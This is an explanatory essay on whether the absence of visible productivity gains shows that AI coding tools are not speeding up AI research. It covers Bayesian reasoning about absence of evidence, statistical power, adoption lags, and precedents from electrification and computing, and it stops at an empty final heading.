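# Does the lack of visible productivity gains show that AI is not speeding up research?

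## What is the argument from missing productivity gains?

AI coding tools have spread quickly since 2021. Programmers began with tools that finished a line of code, moved on to chatbots, and now often hand whole tasks to coding agents. These agents are programs built on large language models, and they write code, run it, read the errors and try again over many steps. The companies that build AI systems use these tools in their own work, and some of their leaders expect the tools to speed up AI research, which here means all the work of building better AI systems, including ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. Some people hope or fear a stronger effect, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, until progress becomes self-reinforcing.

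Most productivity figures show little or no matching jump. Some economists, programmers and critics of the industry infer from this that AI is not speeding up research and that the predicted runaway will not come. Others reply that the tools are too new for the gains to show, or that the gains exist where the public cannot see them.

### The premises

People usually state the argument in fragments. Spelled out, it runs:

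1. Programmers and AI researchers widely use coding assistants (any AI tool that helps to write software, from autocomplete to agents).
2. If these tools greatly sped up research, output would have surged by now, and the surge would show in the figures.
3. The figures show no surge.
4. So coding assistants do not greatly speed up research.
5. So fully automated research will not bring explosive growth either.

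The reasoning down to step 4 is valid, so anyone who rejects step 4 has to reject a premise. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which contains unstated assumptions about how large a speed-up counts as great, how long the effect should take and which figures should show it. Industry leaders encouraged this premise by predicting how much coding work AI would do, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of output. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) recalled that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. A month later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI would do perhaps half of the development on one project within a year.

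Step 5 does not follow from step 4 without the further premise that a system able to do all of AI research would affect progress in much the same way as a tool that helps with part of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that current systems help with code, papers and training data but struggle with longer and vaguer tasks, while future ones might run the whole cycle from choosing the question to testing the new model. It concludes that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. Weak gains from today's tools are little evidence against that view. Anthropic described the remaining gap in a June 2026 post, reporting that Claude did well on experiments that somebody had already specified but much less well at judging which goals to pursue.

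A person can just as coherently accept the productivity gains and doubt the explosion. The technologist Ramez Naam sorts AI self-improvement into five types, ranging from ordinary productivity gains to a runaway loop. He thinks the ordinary gains have arrived but is sceptical of the runaway loop.

So the two conclusions need different evidence. Trials with developers, the records of research teams and the measured rate of AI progress all bear on step 4. Step 5 depends on how progress responds when total research effort (people, computing power for experiments, and AI labour) grows far beyond anything yet tried. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask what would happen if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on AI. They find that the existing debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments. Disappointing figures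 for today's tools can still matter to step 5, but only indirectly. For instance, if a shortage of computing power holds back a lab full of coding agents, the same shortage might hold back a lab with no human researchers.

### From a model's ability to the economy

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things and calling them all productivity. In causal order, these are what models can do, how much people use them, how fast someone finishes a task with them, how much a team produces, how fast AI itself improves, and how productive the economy is.

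A common measure of model ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* explains that a model's horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at that rate means the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can replace an employee for two hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes readers for taking METR's trend line as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, when the study contains little about that.

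The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar purpose. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, so that people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The points have no natural unit, but Naam relays Epoch's rule of thumb that five more points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

"AI writes most of our code" describes how much a company uses AI, which is separate from how much its productivity has risen. Amodei insisted on this distinction in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to a summary on the site Stellar Moments, he described five stages: models write 90% of the code, then all of it; they handle 90% of software tasks from end to end, then all of those; and finally demand for software engineers falls by 90%. A company can reach the first stage and still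 ship the same products with the same staff.

Most personal testimony is about speed on a task. The usual term is uplift, where 2x means that a person or team gets twice as much work done with AI as without it. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked participants how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported gains, but it expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. A person who can produce a chart or a script in minutes will produce many that would not have been worth an afternoon's work.

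Between the individual task and the work as a whole, simple arithmetic shrinks the gain further. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. In a note on Anthropic, METR (2026) modelled this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its share. If coding took a share β of working time before AI, and the amount of code has since risen by a factor M while the other work has not changed, then

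researcher uplift = M^β.

With β at one half and M at 8, the result is 8^0.5, or about 2.83, so eight times the code gives less than three times the research labour. More flexible formulas, which vary how easily coding can substitute for other work, give similar results, between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. These estimates assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, so they could be too high if models write wordier code than people. They could also be too low, because they leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

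Work can also queue at later steps in a team's process. Philipp Dubach cites measurements of more than 10,000 developers in June 2025 by Faros AI, which sells software analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) but completed only 21% more tasks, and measures of delivery for the whole organisation stayed flat. These figures come from a vendor and compare teams without an experiment, but they illustrate how output can nearly double at one step while the gain is hard to detect a few steps later.

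The argument is about research acceleration, which is a rise in the pace of AI progress above what it would have been without AI's help. Labour is only one input to that pace, because experiments also need computing power. Economists measure how strongly the pace depends on labour with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the elasticity were 0.5, a round number chosen for illustration, an uplift of 2.83x for every researcher in a lab would raise the pace of progress by a factor of 2.83^0.5, or about 1.7. The initial eightfold gain can therefore shrink to a 70% gain without anyone having made a mistake or lied.

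Faster progress also produces more capable models, which may speed up research again. People call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but METR staff who surveyed the term found that some writers apply it to any such feedback and others only to feedback strong enough for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. They prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. A lab can have real uplift and research acceleration without being close to that point.

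The last quantity is the productivity of the economy, usually measured as output per hour worked. If an industry that makes up 1% of national output becomes 70% more productive, total output rises once by about 0.7%. Spread over three years, that is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Any larger effect will come only after other industries use the better AI models. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions even that later effect. Economic models usually predict more growth from more researchers, it argues, but the world has already added a great many, and new ideas still face barriers to implementation.

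So national productivity statistics can stay flat even when work inside a few laboratories changes a lot. Defenders of the laboratories sometimes forget that a large rise in a time horizon or in lines of code doesn't establish that research has become faster, either.

### How recent the tools are

The phrase "coding assistants" in premise 1 covers several different kinds of product. In June 2021, GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers began to describe a problem in words and paste the answer into their files. With both tools, the programmer still had to run the code, find what was wrong and ask again.

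Anthropic's Claude Code, first released in February 2025, took over much of that loop. It works inside the programmer's own project, editing files, running tests and responding to the results. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that many developers were now running agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard even to define how long one task took. During 2026 companies also gave agents longer jobs with less supervision.

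In November 2026, Claude Code was 21 months old, and people had been managing several agents at once for even less time. If "widespread use" began with Copilot, there are five years in which to look for a surge, but there are less than two if only agents could have caused one.

### Who holds what

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, made an early version of the sceptical case. After, by his count, 18 months of promises that generative AI would "10x" coding, he pointed to two new studies. One, of 800 programmers, found little improvement and more bugs. The other found a 26% gain for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. Marcus argued that a tenfold gain would have produced much larger effects, and that achieving one requires a deep conceptual understanding that the models lack. His inference is sound as evidence against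 a tenfold gain, but people sometimes take it further. It doesn't rule out a gain of about a quarter, and it concerns tools that predate Claude Code.

In 2025 the programmer Mike Judge looked for productivity gains in the software market rather than in studies of developers. He asked why, if so many programmers had become so productive, there was no flood of shovelware, meaning low-quality, hastily made apps and games. OSnews' *Vibecoding* combined his question with premise 1, arguing that adoption was as wide as anyone could imagine, so the tools must not work. In *I've got your shovelware right here*, Searls (2025) objected that much of Judge's data ended around March and April 2025, just when Searls thought the tools had become worth using.

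By 2026 some sceptics no longer doubted the models' abilities. The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI was already smarter than people in many respects, yet daily life had hardly changed and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. He quoted Clifford Sosin, who thinks that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be incremental: "No takeoff. No explosion." Sosin thinks the need for contact with reality limits progress, because better reasoning fills gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. This is nearly the opposite of Marcus's diagnosis, under which better models could still bring the surge. If Sosin is right, they would help much less.

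People who blame lags accept that the gains are small or hard to see, but dispute what that means. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI systems into their workflows. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other frictions, which, unlike a delay, may not go away by themselves. Smith later argued on Noahpinion that technologies tend to do little for productivity until they cross a threshold of usefulness, and then raise it a lot, quickly, in the places that adopt them.

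Patel (2025) rejected the appeal to lags as "cope for missing capabilities", meaning an excuse for what the models cannot yet do. But he agreed that AI was already providing value in coding, and he expected AI with fully human-like abilities within a decade or two. He treats the missing gains as evidence about present models and does not draw a conclusion like step 5.

A third group holds that premise 3 is false where it matters most, inside AI companies. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these companies have stronger models than they release and run them on a scale that outside users cannot match. A surge could therefore begin inside a laboratory well before it appeared in any public data series. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),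 which estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before and attributes much of the difference to AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) falls between the camps. It leaves open whether the faster growth in AI companies' revenue was a true acceleration or only reflected Anthropic, the fastest grower, becoming a larger part of the total.

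Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded the difficulty but defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

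## When does seeing no effect count as evidence that there is none?

Flat productivity figures support the sceptics only if the figures would have looked different had AI been speeding up research. People conclude every day that something is absent because they don't see it, and they are often right, despite the old slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In *You look but do not find*, Brown and Key (2019) describe a person who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, sees only books there and concludes that the keys are somewhere else.

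Cook (2011) argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" rests on a confusion between evidence and proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that the bird is extinct, even though it is logically possible that one survives. Similar reasoning failed for the coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils and believed extinct until a fisherman caught one in 1938. People would have been much more likely to notice a large flightless bird on an inhabited island than a fish in the deep sea.

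How strongly a failed search counts as evidence against an effect depends on how likely the search was to find the effect if it existed. A search for productivity gains can fail because the gains have not yet reached where people are looking, or because they are too small to distinguish from noise.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. In its odds form, it reads

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

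The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that AI is speeding up research, and the observation is that some set of figures shows no gain.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is speeding up research, then checks a coarse measure, such as national productivity, and sees no gain. If this measure would show no gain 98% of the time without acceleration and 90% of the time with it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The odds of acceleration therefore fall from 1 to 0.92, and the person's belief in it falls from 50% to about 48%.

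Now suppose the person has a more sensitive measure, such as a good record of how quickly a laboratory's research moves, that would miss real acceleration only 20% of the time. The ratio becomes 0.20/0.98, or about 0.20, and belief in acceleration falls from 50% to about 17%. Both measures showed no gain, and the conclusions differ only because the first was much more likely to miss a real effect.

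Ben Kuhn illustrates how absence can be weak evidence with the example of a sign over his front door saying that Ben lives there. The sign would be strong evidence of his name, but its absence is hardly evidence against it, because few people put up such signs. He adds that if an observation would support a hypothesis, not seeing it cannot also support that hypothesis. In the coarse example, a visible gain would have raised belief from 50% to 83%, so seeing no gain has to lower it a little. Anyone who would have taken a productivity surge as proof of AI's power therefore has to count its absence as at least weak evidence against it.

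If ten independent measures were all as coarse as the first and none showed an effect, belief in an effect would fall from 50% to about 30%. But the available measures are far from independent. National productivity, industry productivity and company accounts all depend on the same firms learning to use the same tools, so whatever delays the effect in one will probably delay it in the others. Finding no effect in ten such series may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than finding none in one.

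### Statistical power

People can often calculate the chance of missing a real effect. Statisticians work with its complement, statistical power, which is the chance that a study or data series detects an effect of a given size if it exists.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. A calculation had suggested that 1,800 patients were needed, but the trial enrolled 100. It therefore had only a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin. The investigators found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective. But a test at the usual 5% level also has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely whether the treatments differed by that margin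 or not at all. The likelihood ratio was 1, so the result was not evidence for or against a difference of that size.

Counting such findings doesn't help much. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Counting studies that "found no gain" from AI could mislead in the same way.

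For national productivity, assume that yearly growth varies independently around a known mean with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 percentage point, and that AI adds a constant amount d to every year. Noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the noise in the average, so the number of years needed is

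n = (2.8 × σ / d)².

This comes to roughly 87 years if AI adds 0.3 points, about eight years if it adds 1 point, and about one year if it adds 3 points.

The 0.3 is close to a real estimate. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* combines the rise in working hours spent using generative AI with the efficiency gain in those hours to estimate a productivity boost of 0.25 to 0.5 points over the past year, and calls even that almost certainly too generous. A real effect of this size could go undetected in the national figures for decades.

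Under the same assumptions, three years with no significant rise would lower belief in an added 0.3 points from 50% to about 49%. One such year would lower belief in an added 3 points from 50% to about 14%, and two would lower it to about 1%. So flat national figures are strong evidence against explosive growth already under way, but almost no evidence against a modest acceleration.

Reporting only whether a result is significant also discards information, and Altman and Bland recommend asking which effect sizes the data cannot rule out. In the example, three years of exactly average growth give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 points either side of zero, which excludes an added 2 points but not an added 0.3. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) makes the same criticism of a study of adenoid surgery in children. Its investigators concluded that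 the operation was not effective, although their interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

EIG compared American industries and found that productivity growth picked up more in those where more firms had adopted AI by 2025. Across all the data, however, the relationship was too weak, given the number of industries, to rule out chance. The result can be accurately reported as either a positive relationship or no statistically significant one, and the comparison has too little statistical power to settle whether AI adoption and productivity growth are related.

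### What breaks the assumptions

Most of the simplifications in the 87-year calculation make the data look more informative than they are. The most serious is the assumption that the baseline mean is known. Syverson (2026) puts growth in American output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, whereas Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, give an average of 2.3% for the decades after the Second World War. The choice of baseline changes the apparent effect of AI by 0.8 points, more than twice the 0.3 points at issue. If economists had to estimate the mean from earlier years with the same noise, they would also need more than 87 of those years, and the underlying rate would have to be constant throughout. Without such a record, no amount of later data would be enough.

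Yearly noise is also probably larger than 1 point. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, find that the standard deviation of this noise is about as large as the shifts in trend of the early 1970s and mid-1990s, which were around 1.5 points. With noise of 1.5 points, it would take nearly 200 years to detect an added 0.3 points and two years to detect an added 3 points. The years are also not independent. Kahn and Rich note that productivity growth typically falls in a recession and rises sharply when a recovery begins, so a few good years may only reflect the business cycle. Statistical agencies also revise the data afterwards.

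Professional forecasters were slow to recognize the American productivity acceleration of the 1990s, which economists now date to the middle of the decade. Edge and colleagues show that in January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office still put long-run growth at 1.2%, slightly lower than two years earlier. The office raised its estimate to 1.8% in 1999 and 2.3% in 2000. A simple rule describes such forecasts well. Each year, forecasters move their estimate of the trend by about 11.5% of the gap between the latest growth figure and their previous estimate. At that pace, it takes almost six years for their estimate to reflect half of a permanent change in growth.

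The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity (output per hour worked) and 21% based on total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain). The model's results were also inconclusive when it was given data only up to 1997, although the earlier surge had already begun. Since the model would probably give inconclusive results in the early years of a real surge, its current results are weak evidence against one.

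Better methods can recover some of the lost statistical power. Kahn and Rich added consumption and workers' pay, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and found that their model would have detected the 1990s shift within two years. *Tracking the new economy* reports that productivity data alone were not enough to establish such a change. But that shift was about 1.6 points in Kahn and Rich's model, five times the modest effect in the example. In *Are We There Yet?*, van Norden (2005) complained that economists had neglected power and used simulations to measure how the delay in detecting a change depends on its size. People who cite a flat series as evidence about AI seldom check how long the effect they are looking for would take to detect.

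### Adding a lag

The calculation so far assumes that the whole effect arrives on the first day. In practice a tool has to reach its users, and their organisations then have to change how they work. A simple way to include both is

visible effect = full effect × share of users reached × share of reorganisation done.

If half the users have the tool and a quarter of the reorganisation is complete, an eighth of the effect is visible. Suppose the full effect is large, at 3 extra percentage points of growth a year. The tool spreads steadily to all users over two years, and reorganisation proceeds steadily over four. Each yearly figure has noise of 1 point and, for simplicity, captures the effect reached by the end of that year. If every year shows no extra growth, someone who began at even odds that the effect is real should revise those odds as follows.

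| Months since release | Users reached | Reorganisation done | Visible effect, in points | Likelihood ratio for that year's flat figure | Belief after all flat years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 24 | 100% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 36 | 100% | 75% | 2.25 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 48 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 0.16 | 4% |

A first year of flat productivity barely weakens the case that AI is speeding up research, but a fourth flat year weakens it substantially. If the full effect were smaller, at 0.3 points, the probability that AI is speeding up research would still be above 49% after four flat years, because noise in the data would hide the effect even without a lag.

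The answer also depends on the date we count the lag from. If we count from the release of Claude Code, a little over a third of the effect would be visible by November 2026, given the lags in the table, and one flat yearly figure would lower belief in a speedup only to about 45%. If we count from the release of GitHub Copilot, the lag would be over by then, and the same figure would lower belief to about 14%.

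Nobody knows the true lag, but flat figures still count as evidence against a large effect. Suppose a person gives equal weight to the lags in the table and to lags two and a half times as long, and sees a single flat figure at month 48. If the effect is large, that figure would be about 15% likely with the short lags and 84% likely with the long ones, or 49% on average. The person's belief in a large effect then falls from 50% to 34%, whereas it would fall to 14% if they considered only the short lags. The long lags account for about 85% of the remaining belief. So it is legitimate to assume a longer lag as flat years go by, but each flat year also makes a large effect less probable overall.

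### What the lag defence has to commit to

The person in that example had written down two lags in advance. Someone who says only that the gains will come later can always choose a longer lag. A flat productivity figure is then equally probable at every date whether or not AI is speeding up research, so no observation can count against the claim. INET, an economics institute, accuses the heads of AI companies of "a deluge of unfalsifiable predictions", and that criticism is fair when the lag is open-ended. Patel's word "cope" also fits this version of the argument best.

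Appeals to history often have this defect. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that analysed nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls. Three years into the official data, AI had not yet produced visible productivity gains, which the article presents as fitting a century-old pattern. That may well be right, but a technology that never raises productivity much would also show no visible gains in its first three years, so the fit is hardly evidence for either side until somebody says when gains should appear.

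In *Productivity paradox*, Pethokoukis (2025) argued that the negligible effect of AI chatbots on productivity should encourage optimists. Flat figures support optimism only if they are more likely when AI is transformative than when it is not. That could be true under the "J-curve" theory, in which firms first put money and effort into new ways of working that the statistics do not count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. But then strong growth during the same early period should have discouraged the optimists, and I doubt many of them would have agreed to this in advance.

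The J-curve theory becomes testable once somebody says when the turning point comes. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the claim that the curve's "harvest phase" has started. If productivity growth falls back while adoption keeps rising, that claim will look wrong.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have been more precise, registering a bet on productivity growth this decade (Marketplace, 2025). According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

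Under the earlier assumptions of Syverson's 1.5% baseline and noise of 1 point a year, Brynjolfsson would win the bet about 17% of the time even if AI had no effect. He would win half the time if AI added 0.3 points in every year of the decade, and almost certainly if it added 3 points. A win for Gordon would lower belief in the 0.3-point effect from 50% to about 38% and practically rule out the 3-point effect. That is a respectable test for one number, although the decade began before ChatGPT existed and something other than AI could decide the result.

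We can also test a precedent by comparing features other than the delay with the present. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* examines the idea that AI is now where the personal computer was before its gains surfaced. It objects that hours worked were still rising between 1987 and 1995, whereas now they are falling. This counts against the analogy but does not rule out a lag, since AI might affect hours differently from the personal computer.

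Anyone who attributes the lack of visible gains to a delay needs to specify where the gains should appear first, as well as how long the delay should last. If AI speeds up coding first, a delay can easily explain flat national figures, but it can't easily explain a well-powered trial that finds no effect among developers using the same tools. If the effect starts inside AI companies, their own records should show it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, accepts that rapid gains could occur inside laboratories before the wider economy feels them. It also points out that the most informative records belong to the companies, which have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Outsiders may have no way to discover that a claim about those records is false, as the redactions in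 METR's study of Anthropic showed.

Sceptics have the same obligation. Marcus met it by arguing specifically against a tenfold gain, which the studies he cited could have detected. Sceptics should also say beforehand what kind of productivity rise would count as evidence. RAND warns in another publication that a temporary surge in investment can raise output per hour without any underlying improvement in innovation. That is a fair reason to look at total factor productivity as well, provided sceptics raise it before output per hour has risen.

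### Systems that do not yet exist

Step 5 of the sceptical argument moves from today's tools to fully automated research, where the likelihood ratio is closer to 1. Flat productivity figures in 2026 are likely if future systems will never cause explosive progress, and nearly as likely if they will but nobody has built them yet. Sarma and colleagues report a strong version of this reply, which holds that current productivity measurements provide no evidence about systems that could overcome the obstacles to their own deployment.

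Flat productivity figures today are slight evidence against a future explosion, because present and future systems may share a bottleneck. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scarce computing power severely limits what extra research labour can do. Flat figures are 95% likely if it does and 80% likely if it does not. Suppose also that fully automated research would have a 10% chance of leading to an explosion with the bottleneck and a 60% chance without it. The overall chance of an explosion is then 35% before we see the flat figures. Afterwards, the bottleneck is about 54% likely and the chance of an explosion is about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the update is small. The flat figures lower the chance of an explosion only by making the bottleneck more likely, and they are weak evidence for the bottleneck.

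How much a finding of no effect should change the date by which a person expects AI to speed up research dramatically depends on how they expect progress to unfold. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view, which they attribute to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on which AI will speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. On that view, if a sensitive measure found no slight acceleration today, a dramatic one should be some way off. The same finding would be much weaker evidence about the date if most of the gain arrives only once AI can do nearly all of the research. National productivity figures cannot support either inference, because they are not sensitive enough to show a slight acceleration.

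## How long did earlier technologies take to raise measured productivity?

People who attribute AI's missing productivity gains to a delay are usually thinking of the computer and the electric motor. The economist Robert Solow gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in a 1987 book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014). Three years later, the economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had followed a similar pattern. "Remember the dynamo" has since been the standard reply to flat productivity figures. How well that reply applies to AI depends on what caused the earlier delays, because some of the causes have no counterpart in software.

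### The electric motor

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet David (1990) found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and put each machine where a shaft could reach it. The first electric motors changed little of this. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the "group drive" system, in which one motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. Owners could often just add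 motors to their existing equipment.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and the owner could alter one department without stopping the others. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

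Rebuilding took so long mainly because the old factories still worked and scrapping them was unprofitable. Cheap power from large central stations also became available only after about 1914. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, many firms built new plants. The electric share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades or so, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

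David and Wright credit both electricity and higher wages for the surge in productivity. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers a second reason to reorganise, and nobody can say how large the surge would have been without them.

The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. Productivity took off around 1919, 38 years after the first power stations but at about the time that electric motors came to supply half of factory power. Most of the delay was slow adoption, so someone who thinks that nearly every programmer already uses AI can't cite the full 38 years as a precedent. They can still cite the years of group drive, when factories used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Those factories counted as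 electrified but had received little of the benefit. A company that adds coding agents but plans, reviews and releases software as before may be in the same position.

### The computer

Solow was writing roughly two decades into the computer era. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, a little under three decades into that era, by about 1.6 percentage points in Kahn and Rich's model. But the surge was short, and Syverson (2022), in his talk *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. The electrical surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s.

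It is also unclear how much of the 1990s surge came from using computers. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 387 American manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009 by the share of their investment that went to computers. Industries one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 10% more output per worker each decade. Almost all of the difference came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359, heavy computer users had at most a few per cent more growth in output per worker by the late 1990s, and this difference had disappeared by 2009.

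A second measure, based on plants' use of 17 advanced manufacturing technologies, showed clearer productivity gains up to the late 1990s in industries that used these technologies more. But output in those industries fell relative to other industries, and productivity rose only because employment fell faster. If computers had been cutting costs, these industries should have expanded. The comparison covers only manufacturing, and it would miss any gain that computers brought to all industries equally. Still, it weakens the explanation that computers raised productivity after a delay, once firms had reorganised.

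Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared the contributions of steam, electricity and computers to growth and found that computers' contribution was already relatively large before 1995. On his account, the gains were present when Solow failed to see them, and much of the paradox came from people expecting too much too soon.

### The productivity J-curve

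Slow adoption and slow rebuilding delay productivity gains. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes another problem, which is that statistics can mismeasure productivity even when the gains are not delayed.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells goods worth $10 million a year. It assigns ten of them for a year to build an online ordering system and teach staff and customers to use it. Sales fall to $9 million while the payroll stays the same, so measured output per worker drops by 10%. But if the new system is worth $1 million, the firm's true output was still $10 million. The next year all 100 employees go back to their usual work, and the system lifts sales to $10.2 million. Measured productivity is now 2% higher than at the start, because the statistics don't count the system as an input. True productivity has not changed, since the extra $0.2 million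 is a return on the firm's investment the year before.

For a whole economy, the calculation starts from the standard growth-accounting formula:

output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + productivity growth.

Statisticians measure everything except the last term, total factor productivity, and obtain it by subtraction. If output grows by 3%, capital earns a third of income and grows by 3%, and labour earns the rest and grows by 0.75%, the inputs explain 1.5 points and productivity gets the other 1.5. When firms build assets that nobody counts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the error is

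true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = h × s × (g_I − g_K).

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment, s is measured investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of investment and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

Early in a boom, investment grows faster than the stock it adds to. Suppose h is 2, s is 2%, investment grows by 30% a year and the stock grows by 10%. The error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 points, so true growth of 2% is measured as 1.2%. Some years later, s has doubled to 4%, investment growth has slowed to 5%, and the stock is still growing by 15%. The error is then −0.8 points, so true growth of 2% is measured as 2.8%. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep investing in hidden assets.

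Estimating h is the difficult part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If a dollar of recorded research capital is associated with more than a dollar of market value, they attribute the excess to hidden assets and the cost of installing new ones. In their regressions, each dollar of recorded research capital is associated with about $1.90 to $3 of market value. The method assumes that share prices are right. If investors were overpaying for AI companies, it would count part of the bubble as hidden capital.

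When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the theory to AI, it explained little of the slowdown in American growth. Annual GDP growth had been about 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI was only $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so companies would have had to spend another $2.70 to $4.10, unmeasured, for every measured dollar to account for the shortfall. They thought that was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years. In a later version, they called the AI effect "small but growing". Their main adjustment, for software and computer hardware, put the level of productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The adjustment therefore added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period, which is small compared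 with the rise of the 1990s.

So the J-curve is a good reason to distrust official productivity figures during an investment boom, but not to dismiss trials with developers, which don't use national accounts. A dip and recovery in measured productivity also doesn't prove that the technology raised true productivity, as the example of the firm with the ordering system shows.

### AI in American factories

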